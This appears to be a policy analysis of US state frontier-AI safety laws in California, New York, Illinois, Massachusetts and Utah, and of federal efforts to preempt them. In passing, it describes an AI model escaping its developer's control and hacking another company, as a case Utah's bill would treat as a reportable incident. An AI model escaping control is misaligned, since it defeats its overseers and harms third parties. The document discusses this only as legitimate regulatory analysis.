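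California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nonetheless opened a formal investigation into what the state calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models, and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 15 November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

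The lawsuit shows that a state will take a leading developer to court within a year of a frontier law taking effect. It is weaker evidence that SB 53 was needed, because the attorney general has other laws to use against companies that mislead the public, and SB 53 expressly leaves them in place.

### A national standard, or existing practice in statutory form

Governors in all three states have presented their laws as a substitute for federal action. In his signing statement, Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Hochul spoke of a "unified benchmark" between leading technology states (IAPP). Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws have created a de facto national compliance standard, since developers will offer their most advanced models in those states and everywhere else.

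The claim is right about the duties. A large developer that wants customers in California, New York and Illinois must publish a framework, report on each new model and disclose certain incidents, and people in the other 47 states also get most of the benefit. Industry is content with this too. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed New York's alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

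Critics reply that the standard mostly puts into law what the companies were already doing. SB 53 includes a finding to that effect, which New York's amended act repeats. If every large developer would have published a framework anyway, California's law and its copies deserve little credit for those frameworks.

One answer is that, according to the same finding, not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail, and competition could erode a voluntary practice, as Anthropic told California's legislators. Another is that the law attaches consequences to statements that used to be voluntary. A developer may not make materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, and must report on the risks of models it has not released. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that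 changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

Singer and colleagues also regard SB 53 as a first step. They want California to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research, which could speed up progress abruptly.

The critics have a stronger case about strictness. The three laws standardise which subjects a framework must cover, but let each company decide how cautious to be on each. A company can also become less cautious, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York and Illinois copied that clause. If the company in the earlier example raised its limit from 80 to 90 and explained why, it could lawfully release a model that scored 85. From 2028 its Illinois auditor would check the company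 against the new limit.

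## Massachusetts, California's second round and the dispute over the next step

The Massachusetts Senate wants outside experts to judge how dangerous the leading AI models are, which none of the three existing frontier AI laws requires. Anthropic supports the proposal, while OpenAI and Google oppose it. California legislators have been working out who is qualified to do such checks.

### Three versions of the Massachusetts proposal

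Senator Barry Finegold filed the first version, S.37, in January 2025, less than four months after Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. S.37 revived most of the vetoed bill. As printed by the Massachusetts Senate, it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training, the model and every modified version under the developer's control. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and required them to hire an outside investigator every year.

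The second version, S.2630, dropped all of that and was nearly a copy of SB 53. It also gave companies 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours.

The third version is part of an economic development bill. On 23 July 2026 Senator Rush offered an amendment, printed as S.3224 (Massachusetts Senate, 2026), that detailed the outside checks. The Senate passed the whole bill, now numbered S.3228, just after midnight.

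| | S.37, January 2025 | S.2630, October 2025 | Senate bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source | SB 1047 | SB 53 | SB 53's terms, with an audit like Illinois's and new evaluations |
| Rule on dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable; shutdown capability | Company follows its own published framework | Outsiders publish their view of the danger; the state cannot use it to halt development |
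| Outside checks | Yearly investigation of compliance | None | Yearly compliance audit, and an independent evaluation at least every 120 days |

The proposal became much weaker in 2025 and then stricter again, but the Senate did not bring back the strictest duties in the first bill, S.37, such as the ban on release. Some of S.37's wording did return in S.3224. Both bills call for the outside checker to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel".

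### Risk reports, audits and evaluations

Under S.3224, each large frontier developer would publish a risk report and renew it at least every 180 days. This public report would cover the company's released models and any internal model that is materially more capable, whereas California's summaries of internal risks are confidential. For each type of catastrophic risk, the company would describe what its models can do, what safeguards it has added and how much risk remains. It would have to give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion, and compare the risk with the level in its previous report.

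The yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. It leaves out the risk reports, because the evaluators would examine those.

The evaluators would independently assess each type of catastrophic risk, how far the company's models can automate AI research, and whether that automation makes the risks larger or harder to monitor. They would say whether they disagree with the company's risk report and whether its redactions were appropriate. They would get access to the company's most capable models and the right to ask questions, and would publish their findings within 30 days of giving them to the company.

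The company in the earlier example set a limit of 80 on its own test for help with biological weapons and released a model that scored 75. An Illinois auditor would pass the company. A Massachusetts evaluator could test the model directly and report that the limit was too high or that the test missed an important danger. But the company could link to that report on its website, as the bill requires, and keep selling the model.

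A developer would have to engage an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report and could never go more than 120 days without an evaluation. If it published reports every 180 days, the evaluations tied to successive reports would be at least 150 days apart, so it would need another in between, making about four a year. If it published a report every 120 days, it could manage with three.

The company would normally pay its evaluators market rates, regardless of their conclusions. The evaluators would have to certify their independence to the attorney general and disclose other recent work for the company. But an evaluator with only a handful of possible clients still has a reason to stay on good terms with them. To address this, the amendment directs the attorney general to arrange pooled or public funding if the legislature provides money, and allows a public rating of evaluators.

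The start dates look rushed. The evaluation duty could apply from 1 January 2027, while the attorney general would have a year after the act takes effect to produce the plan for evaluators' qualifications. Trade groups had already objected to Illinois's simpler audit because no certified auditors or agreed methods existed. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls that argument weak, but Illinois gave companies until 2028. The objection is stronger in Massachusetts, where the work is harder and could start a year earlier.

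### The bill in conference

The House had passed its own $561 million economic development bill by 148 votes to 2, according to Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, July 6-10* (2026). The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* shows that a frontier AI text was also proposed in the House, but the bill passed without one. The Senate then replaced the House's text with its own. Its $575.4 million package also contained a disputed change to a voter-approved tax rebate law, according to Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

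Since 30 July, three senators and three representatives, Finegold among them, have been trying to agree on one text. The end of July used to be the effective deadline for major bills, but *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026) reported that new rules let legislators vote on negotiated bills after that date. The deadline is now 5 January 2027, when the session ends and unfinished bills lapse. The talks were still stuck on 3 December, according to Mendelsohn. The House's lead budget writer said legislators might not finish all twelve bills then in negotiation, while the Senate's said he was optimistic.

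Supporters can point to a July poll in which 75 percent of voters strongly or somewhat supported the proposed rules, according to GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026). The poll came out three days before the Senate debate. Anthropic sponsored it, and it surveyed 1,264 registered voters, according to MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026). The support is probably real, since polls on AI safety usually find a majority in favour, but their respondents seldom hear the case against a bill in much detail.

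### OpenAI's case for laws that match

OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that "mirror one another" until together they amount to a national standard (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). Lehane lists the essential elements as a published safety framework with risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. The article appeared nine days after Illinois's governor signed SB 315 and eight days before the Massachusetts Senate's debate.

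Only Illinois requires all of these. California and New York don't require an audit, so the three laws differ on a point Lehane considers essential. In December 2025, by Nathan Calvin's account, OpenAI wanted New York to align closely with California. In August 2026 it wrote to the Massachusetts negotiators asking them to copy Illinois instead, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). If Illinois had followed the advice OpenAI gave New York, Massachusetts would have no audit requirement to copy. States can therefore converge on stricter rules than the first law set, but only if one of them first goes beyond that law.

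OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." That would be a serious objection if one state required what another prohibited, but here a company could write a single framework covering every state and commission evaluations on top of it. The Cato Institute's *Testimony re bills related artificial intelligence algorithms* argues more persuasively that tests of AI go out of date almost as soon as experts devise them, so states will end up measuring different things. S.3224 avoids part of this problem by leaving the choice of tests to the evaluators, though their reports may then be hard to compare.

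Fowler also compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. The first comparison overstates the Illinois audit, because the auditor does not have to test whether safeguards work.

Another objection is that the reviews would slow the release of models that help defend against cyberattacks. S.3224 does not require companies to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. Some delay is still possible, because a company might hold back a model to avoid a bad report, and answering evaluators' questions would leave staff less time for other work.

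Lehane's warning about "mission creep" is harder to answer. He argues that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who can see classified information. Massachusetts would rely on private evaluators instead of its own officials, but most of those evaluators could not see classified material on nuclear or biological weapons either. They could still find dangers that don't take classified knowledge to detect, and federal testing has so far concentrated on cyberattacks.

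### Anthropic's case for successively stricter laws

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they prefer a federal law. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it wrote that federal rules would be better than a "patchwork of state regulations" but that AI would advance whether or not Washington acted. The companies differ on what states should do in the meantime. Terms.Law (2026), a legal news site, describes Anthropic's strategy as a ratchet, in which each state's law goes further than the last and leads other states to strengthen theirs. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state lobbying, told WIRED that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems.

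Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended this record in a post on 6 December, which appears in translation in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技. Amodei calls SB 53 a start and says its passage let Anthropic promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also credits the company with a key role in Illinois.

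Illinois is the strategy's one clear success. None of the five states Amodei names has yet passed a frontier AI law, and Utah's bill failed. Four of the five have Republican governors and legislatures, and every frontier AI law so far has come from a Democratic state, so a law in one of those four would be better evidence of spread than a law in Massachusetts.

Amodei's account also suggests that a state AI safety bill needs at least one large AI company to be at least neutral. He writes that SB 1047 was almost certain to fail without one, and that SB 53's author had to compromise until a large company besides Anthropic reached that point. Illinois fits this pattern, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the bill while trade groups such as NetChoice fought it. In Massachusetts, OpenAI and Google both oppose the Senate's text, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google,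 OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic is now a large company itself, so the Massachusetts vote will test whether its support alone is enough.

Critics doubt that Anthropic would defend strict state laws when it mattered. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law. In October, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked. It would have overridden some state laws. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the company promised changes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) took the draft as a sign that Anthropic would settle for too little. Amodei now concedes that the draft's preemption wording was too broad and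 says he had not read it. He says Anthropic wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. That is the right position for a company pursuing a ratchet, but state legislators have good reason to check it against the next draft.

### The commercial interests

Both strategies suit the companies that promote them. OpenAI would face fewer public assessments and less risk of an embarrassing report a few weeks after it releases a model. Google has the same interest. Uniform rules also save every developer some legal work, although the saving is small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

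Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded developer, so a law that makes outside checks compulsory would impose on its rivals a burden it says it is willing to accept anyway. It has spent money making the case for such checks, including on the Massachusetts poll. A photograph with Moberg's report shows Anthropic's logo on the backdrop as Finegold spoke at an Axios event in October. Amodei admits that the company is not free of bias but attributes many of its disagreements with safety campaigners to its experience of training and releasing models.

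Legislators can't settle the question by asking who profits, since both sides do. The Senate's text would let evaluators contradict Anthropic as publicly as they could anyone else. The stronger reason for caution is that Anthropic helped to promote a bill whose evaluations only a few organisations can currently perform, and a legislature with little technical staff will struggle to judge the quality of their work.

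### Verification in California and Virginia

California's SB 813 takes up that problem through independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state approves to check AI systems against safety standards. The version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, with support from the nonprofit Fathom, would have made certification voluntary and given developers that sought it a defence against lawsuits over harm their systems caused.

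That first design offered companies a reward for joining, whereas the Massachusetts Senate's would impose an obligation. A voluntary scheme is easier to pass because no company has to join it, but it has a serious weakness. If developers can choose their verifier, verifiers can win business by being lenient, because developers gain more from a certificate that protects them in court when it takes less work to get. The state would have to withdraw approval from lax verifiers, which takes the kind of expertise the scheme was meant to supply. In Massachusetts the company would also choose its evaluator, but a favourable report would not shield it from a lawsuit.

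AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, centers on a state register of people and firms that audit AI, with a way for the public to report misconduct. California has no frontier audits yet for the register to cover, so it could be useful sooner to Illinois, whose developers will need auditors from 2028.

Newsom also issued Executive Order N-9-26, with recommendations due in November 2026. He leaves office in January, so a new governor will decide what to do with any bill that comes out of the recommendations. These measures show that passing SB 53 did not close the subject in California, although McMahon-Howard's findings on rape law reform might have led us to expect that it would. But they are only a small step towards a stricter law, because they increase the supply of checkers without adding to what SB 53 requires of developers.

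Virginia's legislators have also considered independent verification organisations. S.3224 includes the idea too, directing the Massachusetts attorney general to explore licensing evaluators for harms below the catastrophic level. If Virginia passed a voluntary scheme, it could spread as the state's privacy law did, and lawmakers in states that adopted one might see less need for compulsory evaluation.

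### How to read the result in Massachusetts

If Massachusetts enacts the evaluation requirement, it will break the pattern CSIS described, in which heavier proposals stall, and show that a strict clause can pass despite opposition from two of the largest developers. Enactment would be much weaker evidence about whether the clause will spread, because Massachusetts is another Democratic state and has an unusually committed sponsor on the negotiating committee.

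If the whole package fails on 5 January, that will be weak evidence about support for AI rules. The AI section is part of a bill that also covers housing and business spending and is caught up in an argument over tax rebates, and the negotiators have eleven other bills to deal with. Finegold could file the proposal again within days, as he did near the start of the last session.

The most informative failure would be a final bill that passes without the evaluations. If the negotiators kept only the yearly audit, they would have chosen the Illinois standard, which OpenAI asked for, over a stricter text. If they removed the whole section, the most likely explanations would be the House's lack of interest and Governor Healey's wish to attract AI companies. Either result would support Amodei's view that a frontier bill needs a second large company to stop opposing it.

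## How the federal government can stop, absorb or weaken state frontier laws

Congress could override every state frontier AI law with a single statute, but it has not passed one. The Trump administration has tried to slow the states by other means. Its clearest success was in Utah, where a bill close to California's SB 53 stalled days after the White House sent a one-sentence memo opposing it.

### The Utah bill

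Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, introduced HB 286 for the 2026 session. The January text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), used the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53, required frameworks to cover the same ten subjects, and set the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. Its fines matched New York's.

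HB 286 went further than any of the three enacted laws in some respects. It would have counted the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, as an incident even if nobody was hurt. So a developer whose model escaped and hacked another company might have had to report it to Utah.

The largest addition concerned children. A large developer whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors would have had to publish and follow a child protection plan. It would also have had to report cases in which the chatbot treated a minor in a way that would count as recklessly causing injury or severe distress if a human had done it.

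Utah's HB 286 cleared a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the majority leader of Utah's Senate a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda but gives no legal reason. Officials had already spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill without offering changes that would satisfy them, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop*.

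Days later the House majority leader moved to "circle" the bill, which sets it aside, and it never got a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*. (Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill died in the Senate, but the radio station's account of the House floor is more detailed.) The House speaker said legislators would keep studying the bill and that he understood the administration's concerns.

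HB 286 shows that Republicans will vote for a version of California's template, at least in committee and when it includes protections for children. It doesn't show how many would have voted for it on the floor, because the bill was circled, which avoided a vote. The children's provisions may also have been the main reason for their support. In the floor debate, Fiefia described a teenager who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. A bill about catastrophic risk alone might have had less support.

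The timing and the speaker's remark both suggest that the memo killed the Utah bill, but one case cannot prove it, because legislative leaders set bills aside for many reasons. A researcher using event-history analysis would record a 0 for Utah in 2026, the same as for a state where nobody had proposed a frontier law.

White House pressure seems to work better on the president's own party. The Democratic governors of New York and Illinois both signed frontier laws after Trump's executive order against state AI laws, the RAISE Act eight days later and SB 315 nearly seven months later. If Republican legislatures give way and Democratic ones don't, the administration could confine frontier laws to Democratic states without winning in court. But sponsoring the bill did Fiefia no obvious harm. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, though several factors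 may have contributed, and he can bring the bill back in 2027.

### The executive order and the courts

Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, tells the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is challenging state AI laws. The order also makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

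An executive order alone cannot displace a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

No one seems to have challenged a frontier AI law in court yet. Broadband Breakfast's 29 November review of the year's preemption fights lists only the suits that xAI and the Justice Department brought against Colorado. The state replaced its act before a court decided either case. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI could lead to the first challenge if the state relies on SB 53 and OpenAI contests the law in its defence.

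The task force would have a hard time challenging SB 53. Congress has passed no frontier safety statute that the law could conflict with, and the pork ruling made it difficult to challenge a state law merely because it affects business elsewhere. The free speech argument against compelled disclosure, which helped defeat Hawaii's deepfake law, looks more promising.

In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement setting out another theory, that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even if a court accepted the theory, it would be hard to apply to laws that require companies to publish and report information but don't tell them how a model must answer its users.

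### The bills in Congress

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House tried again in March 2026 with a framework that would bar states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States could still enforce general child-protection laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

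Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preemption before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed. Anthropic's Mythos announcement helped persuade her, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. In June they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they introduced a much revised version of its frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the House sent to committee.

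The June draft would bring most of the state template into federal law, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows in detail. The table compares the draft and the FRONTIER Act with the state laws.

| | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries the heavier duties | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
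| Outside checks | Yearly compliance audit, in Illinois only | Licensed verifier every six months, on compliance and on whether safeguards are adequate | Yearly compliance audit; for the largest developers, also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |
| Loss of control that injures nobody | Not an incident | An incident | An incident |
| Whistleblower protection | California and Illinois | Yes | No |
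| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day | Same, and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |

The FRONTIER Act's spending test partly restores the one New York dropped, so the act could cover start-ups with revenue well below $500 million. But a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent only $800 million on AI in three years would not have to meet the federal framework and audit requirements, though all three state laws would cover it if it had trained a frontier model.

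The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same 36 months to have a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

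If a company set its own limit at 80 on a biological weapons test, the federal verifier, unlike an Illinois auditor, would have to consider whether 80 was low enough. The verifier would have a reason not to be lenient, because it could lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to be inadequately protected. It would also have to weigh benefits against disasters that have never happened, and there is no agreed way to do that.

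A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development or use for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, which the secretary could renew. None of the three state laws grants this power. But the commerce secretary answers to the president, so an administration that disliked regulation could leave the power unused. State attorneys general could sue for penalties under the bill but could not issue suspension orders.

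Two other proposals are less settled. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). According to Stanciuc, Anthropic's proposal, which leaked in October, was weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it would not have required evaluators to be licensed and would have let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

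### Which state rules would fall

The June draft would have barred states for three years from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize". It lists California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarking AI-generated media, separately under preemption. The draft itself makes no such distinction, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out, and states would have lost the power to enforce any of them.

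The FRONTIER Act would affect fewer state laws. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, rules on those who deploy or use AI, and laws protecting minors, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
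|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks, risk reports and incident reports in all three states | Falls for three years | Falls, if courts follow the sponsors' stated aim |
| Illinois's audit | Falls for three years | Same |
| Massachusetts's proposed evaluations | Barred for three years | Barred |
| Whistleblower sections in California and Illinois | Unclear | Probably stand |
| California's training-data summaries | Fall for three years | Probably stand |
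| California's watermarking rules | Fall in part for three years | Probably stand |
| A child protection plan like Utah's | Probably stands, unless it dictates how a company trains its model | Probably stands |
| Colorado's rules on AI in hiring and lending | Mostly stand | Stand |

The doubt in the right-hand column comes from the word "new". Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets, but a state could argue that a duty companies already have is not new. If a court agreed, the three existing laws would survive, but Massachusetts could not go beyond them. That would keep the state template at its current strictness, which may be close to the aim of OpenAI's reverse federalism.

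The reach of Anthropic's draft is impossible to state exactly until the company rewrites its preemption wording.

### Floors and ceilings

A federal law can set a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that stops them from going further. If Congress had made SB 53 a national ceiling in 2025, Illinois could not have added its audit requirement. With a floor instead, SB 53's duties would have applied in all fifty states, and Illinois could still have added the requirement.

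Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft turned the existing floor into "a federal ceiling". That month, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote to oppose its preemption clause, warning that technology companies would use it in court against other state measures. The bill's sponsors reply that companies need one clear standard. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasts the FRONTIER Act with a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte.

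A supporter of strict rules might reasonably accept a federal ceiling such as the FRONTIER Act, which would be stricter for the largest developers than anything a state has enacted. But if a new danger appeared later, only Congress could respond. Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept preemption only in exchange for a strong federal framework, and only for the functions that framework covers.

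On 19 November Trahan published a new summary of the bill that calls for "floor preemption", meaning the bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place.

A federal floor would still require someone to decide which state laws are more protective. Suppose the federal law required a yearly audit and allowed 15 days for incident reports. New York's law requires no audit but allows only 72 hours. New York's deadline would survive if courts compared the laws clause by clause, but if they compared each law as a whole, New York's might count as weaker and be preempted entirely. The Clean Air Act settles this question for California's vehicle emission standards by comparing them with the federal standards in aggregate. A floor for frontier AI would need its own rule.

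### When a state accepts a federal standard

The state laws also let states defer to federal rules voluntarily, through equivalence clauses. A state can designate a federal standard at least as strict as its own, and companies can then meet that standard instead. In California, a company that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates SB 53, so the state can still enforce the law. Utah's HB 286 would have let the state's AI office create a similar option for incident reports.

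A lax designation would do more damage in Illinois because the clause there covers the whole act, not just incident reporting. But Illinois also requires the federal standard to include outside audits at least as rigorous as its own, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. The voluntary federal testing programme that Trump ordered in June 2026 would therefore not qualify, though the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit might.

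The June draft's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would match California's, but New York and Illinois would have trouble treating it as equivalent to their 72-hour deadlines.

Equivalence clauses matter if Congress sets a floor, or if a federal agency issues a standard without preempting state law. They do not help a state if Congress imposes a ceiling, because the state cannot hold out for an equivalent federal standard once it has lost the law that the standard would replace.

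### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act lapses with the present Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In a Democratic House, the version to watch is Trahan's, which would set a federal floor.

President Trump can still veto a federal AI bill, and Democrats would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the Cato Institute, expects the veto to push Democrats towards lighter rules. Republicans can't pass a federal ceiling on state rules without Democratic votes. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, had already argued in June that preemption would take a bipartisan bargain, and the election makes such a bargain harder to avoid.

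If Congress deadlocks, the state laws will stay in force. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Until it does, the administration can sue states, attach conditions to funding and send letters to state legislators. One such letter concerned a bill by Fiefia, who moves to Utah's Senate in January, and the next may concern another of his bills.
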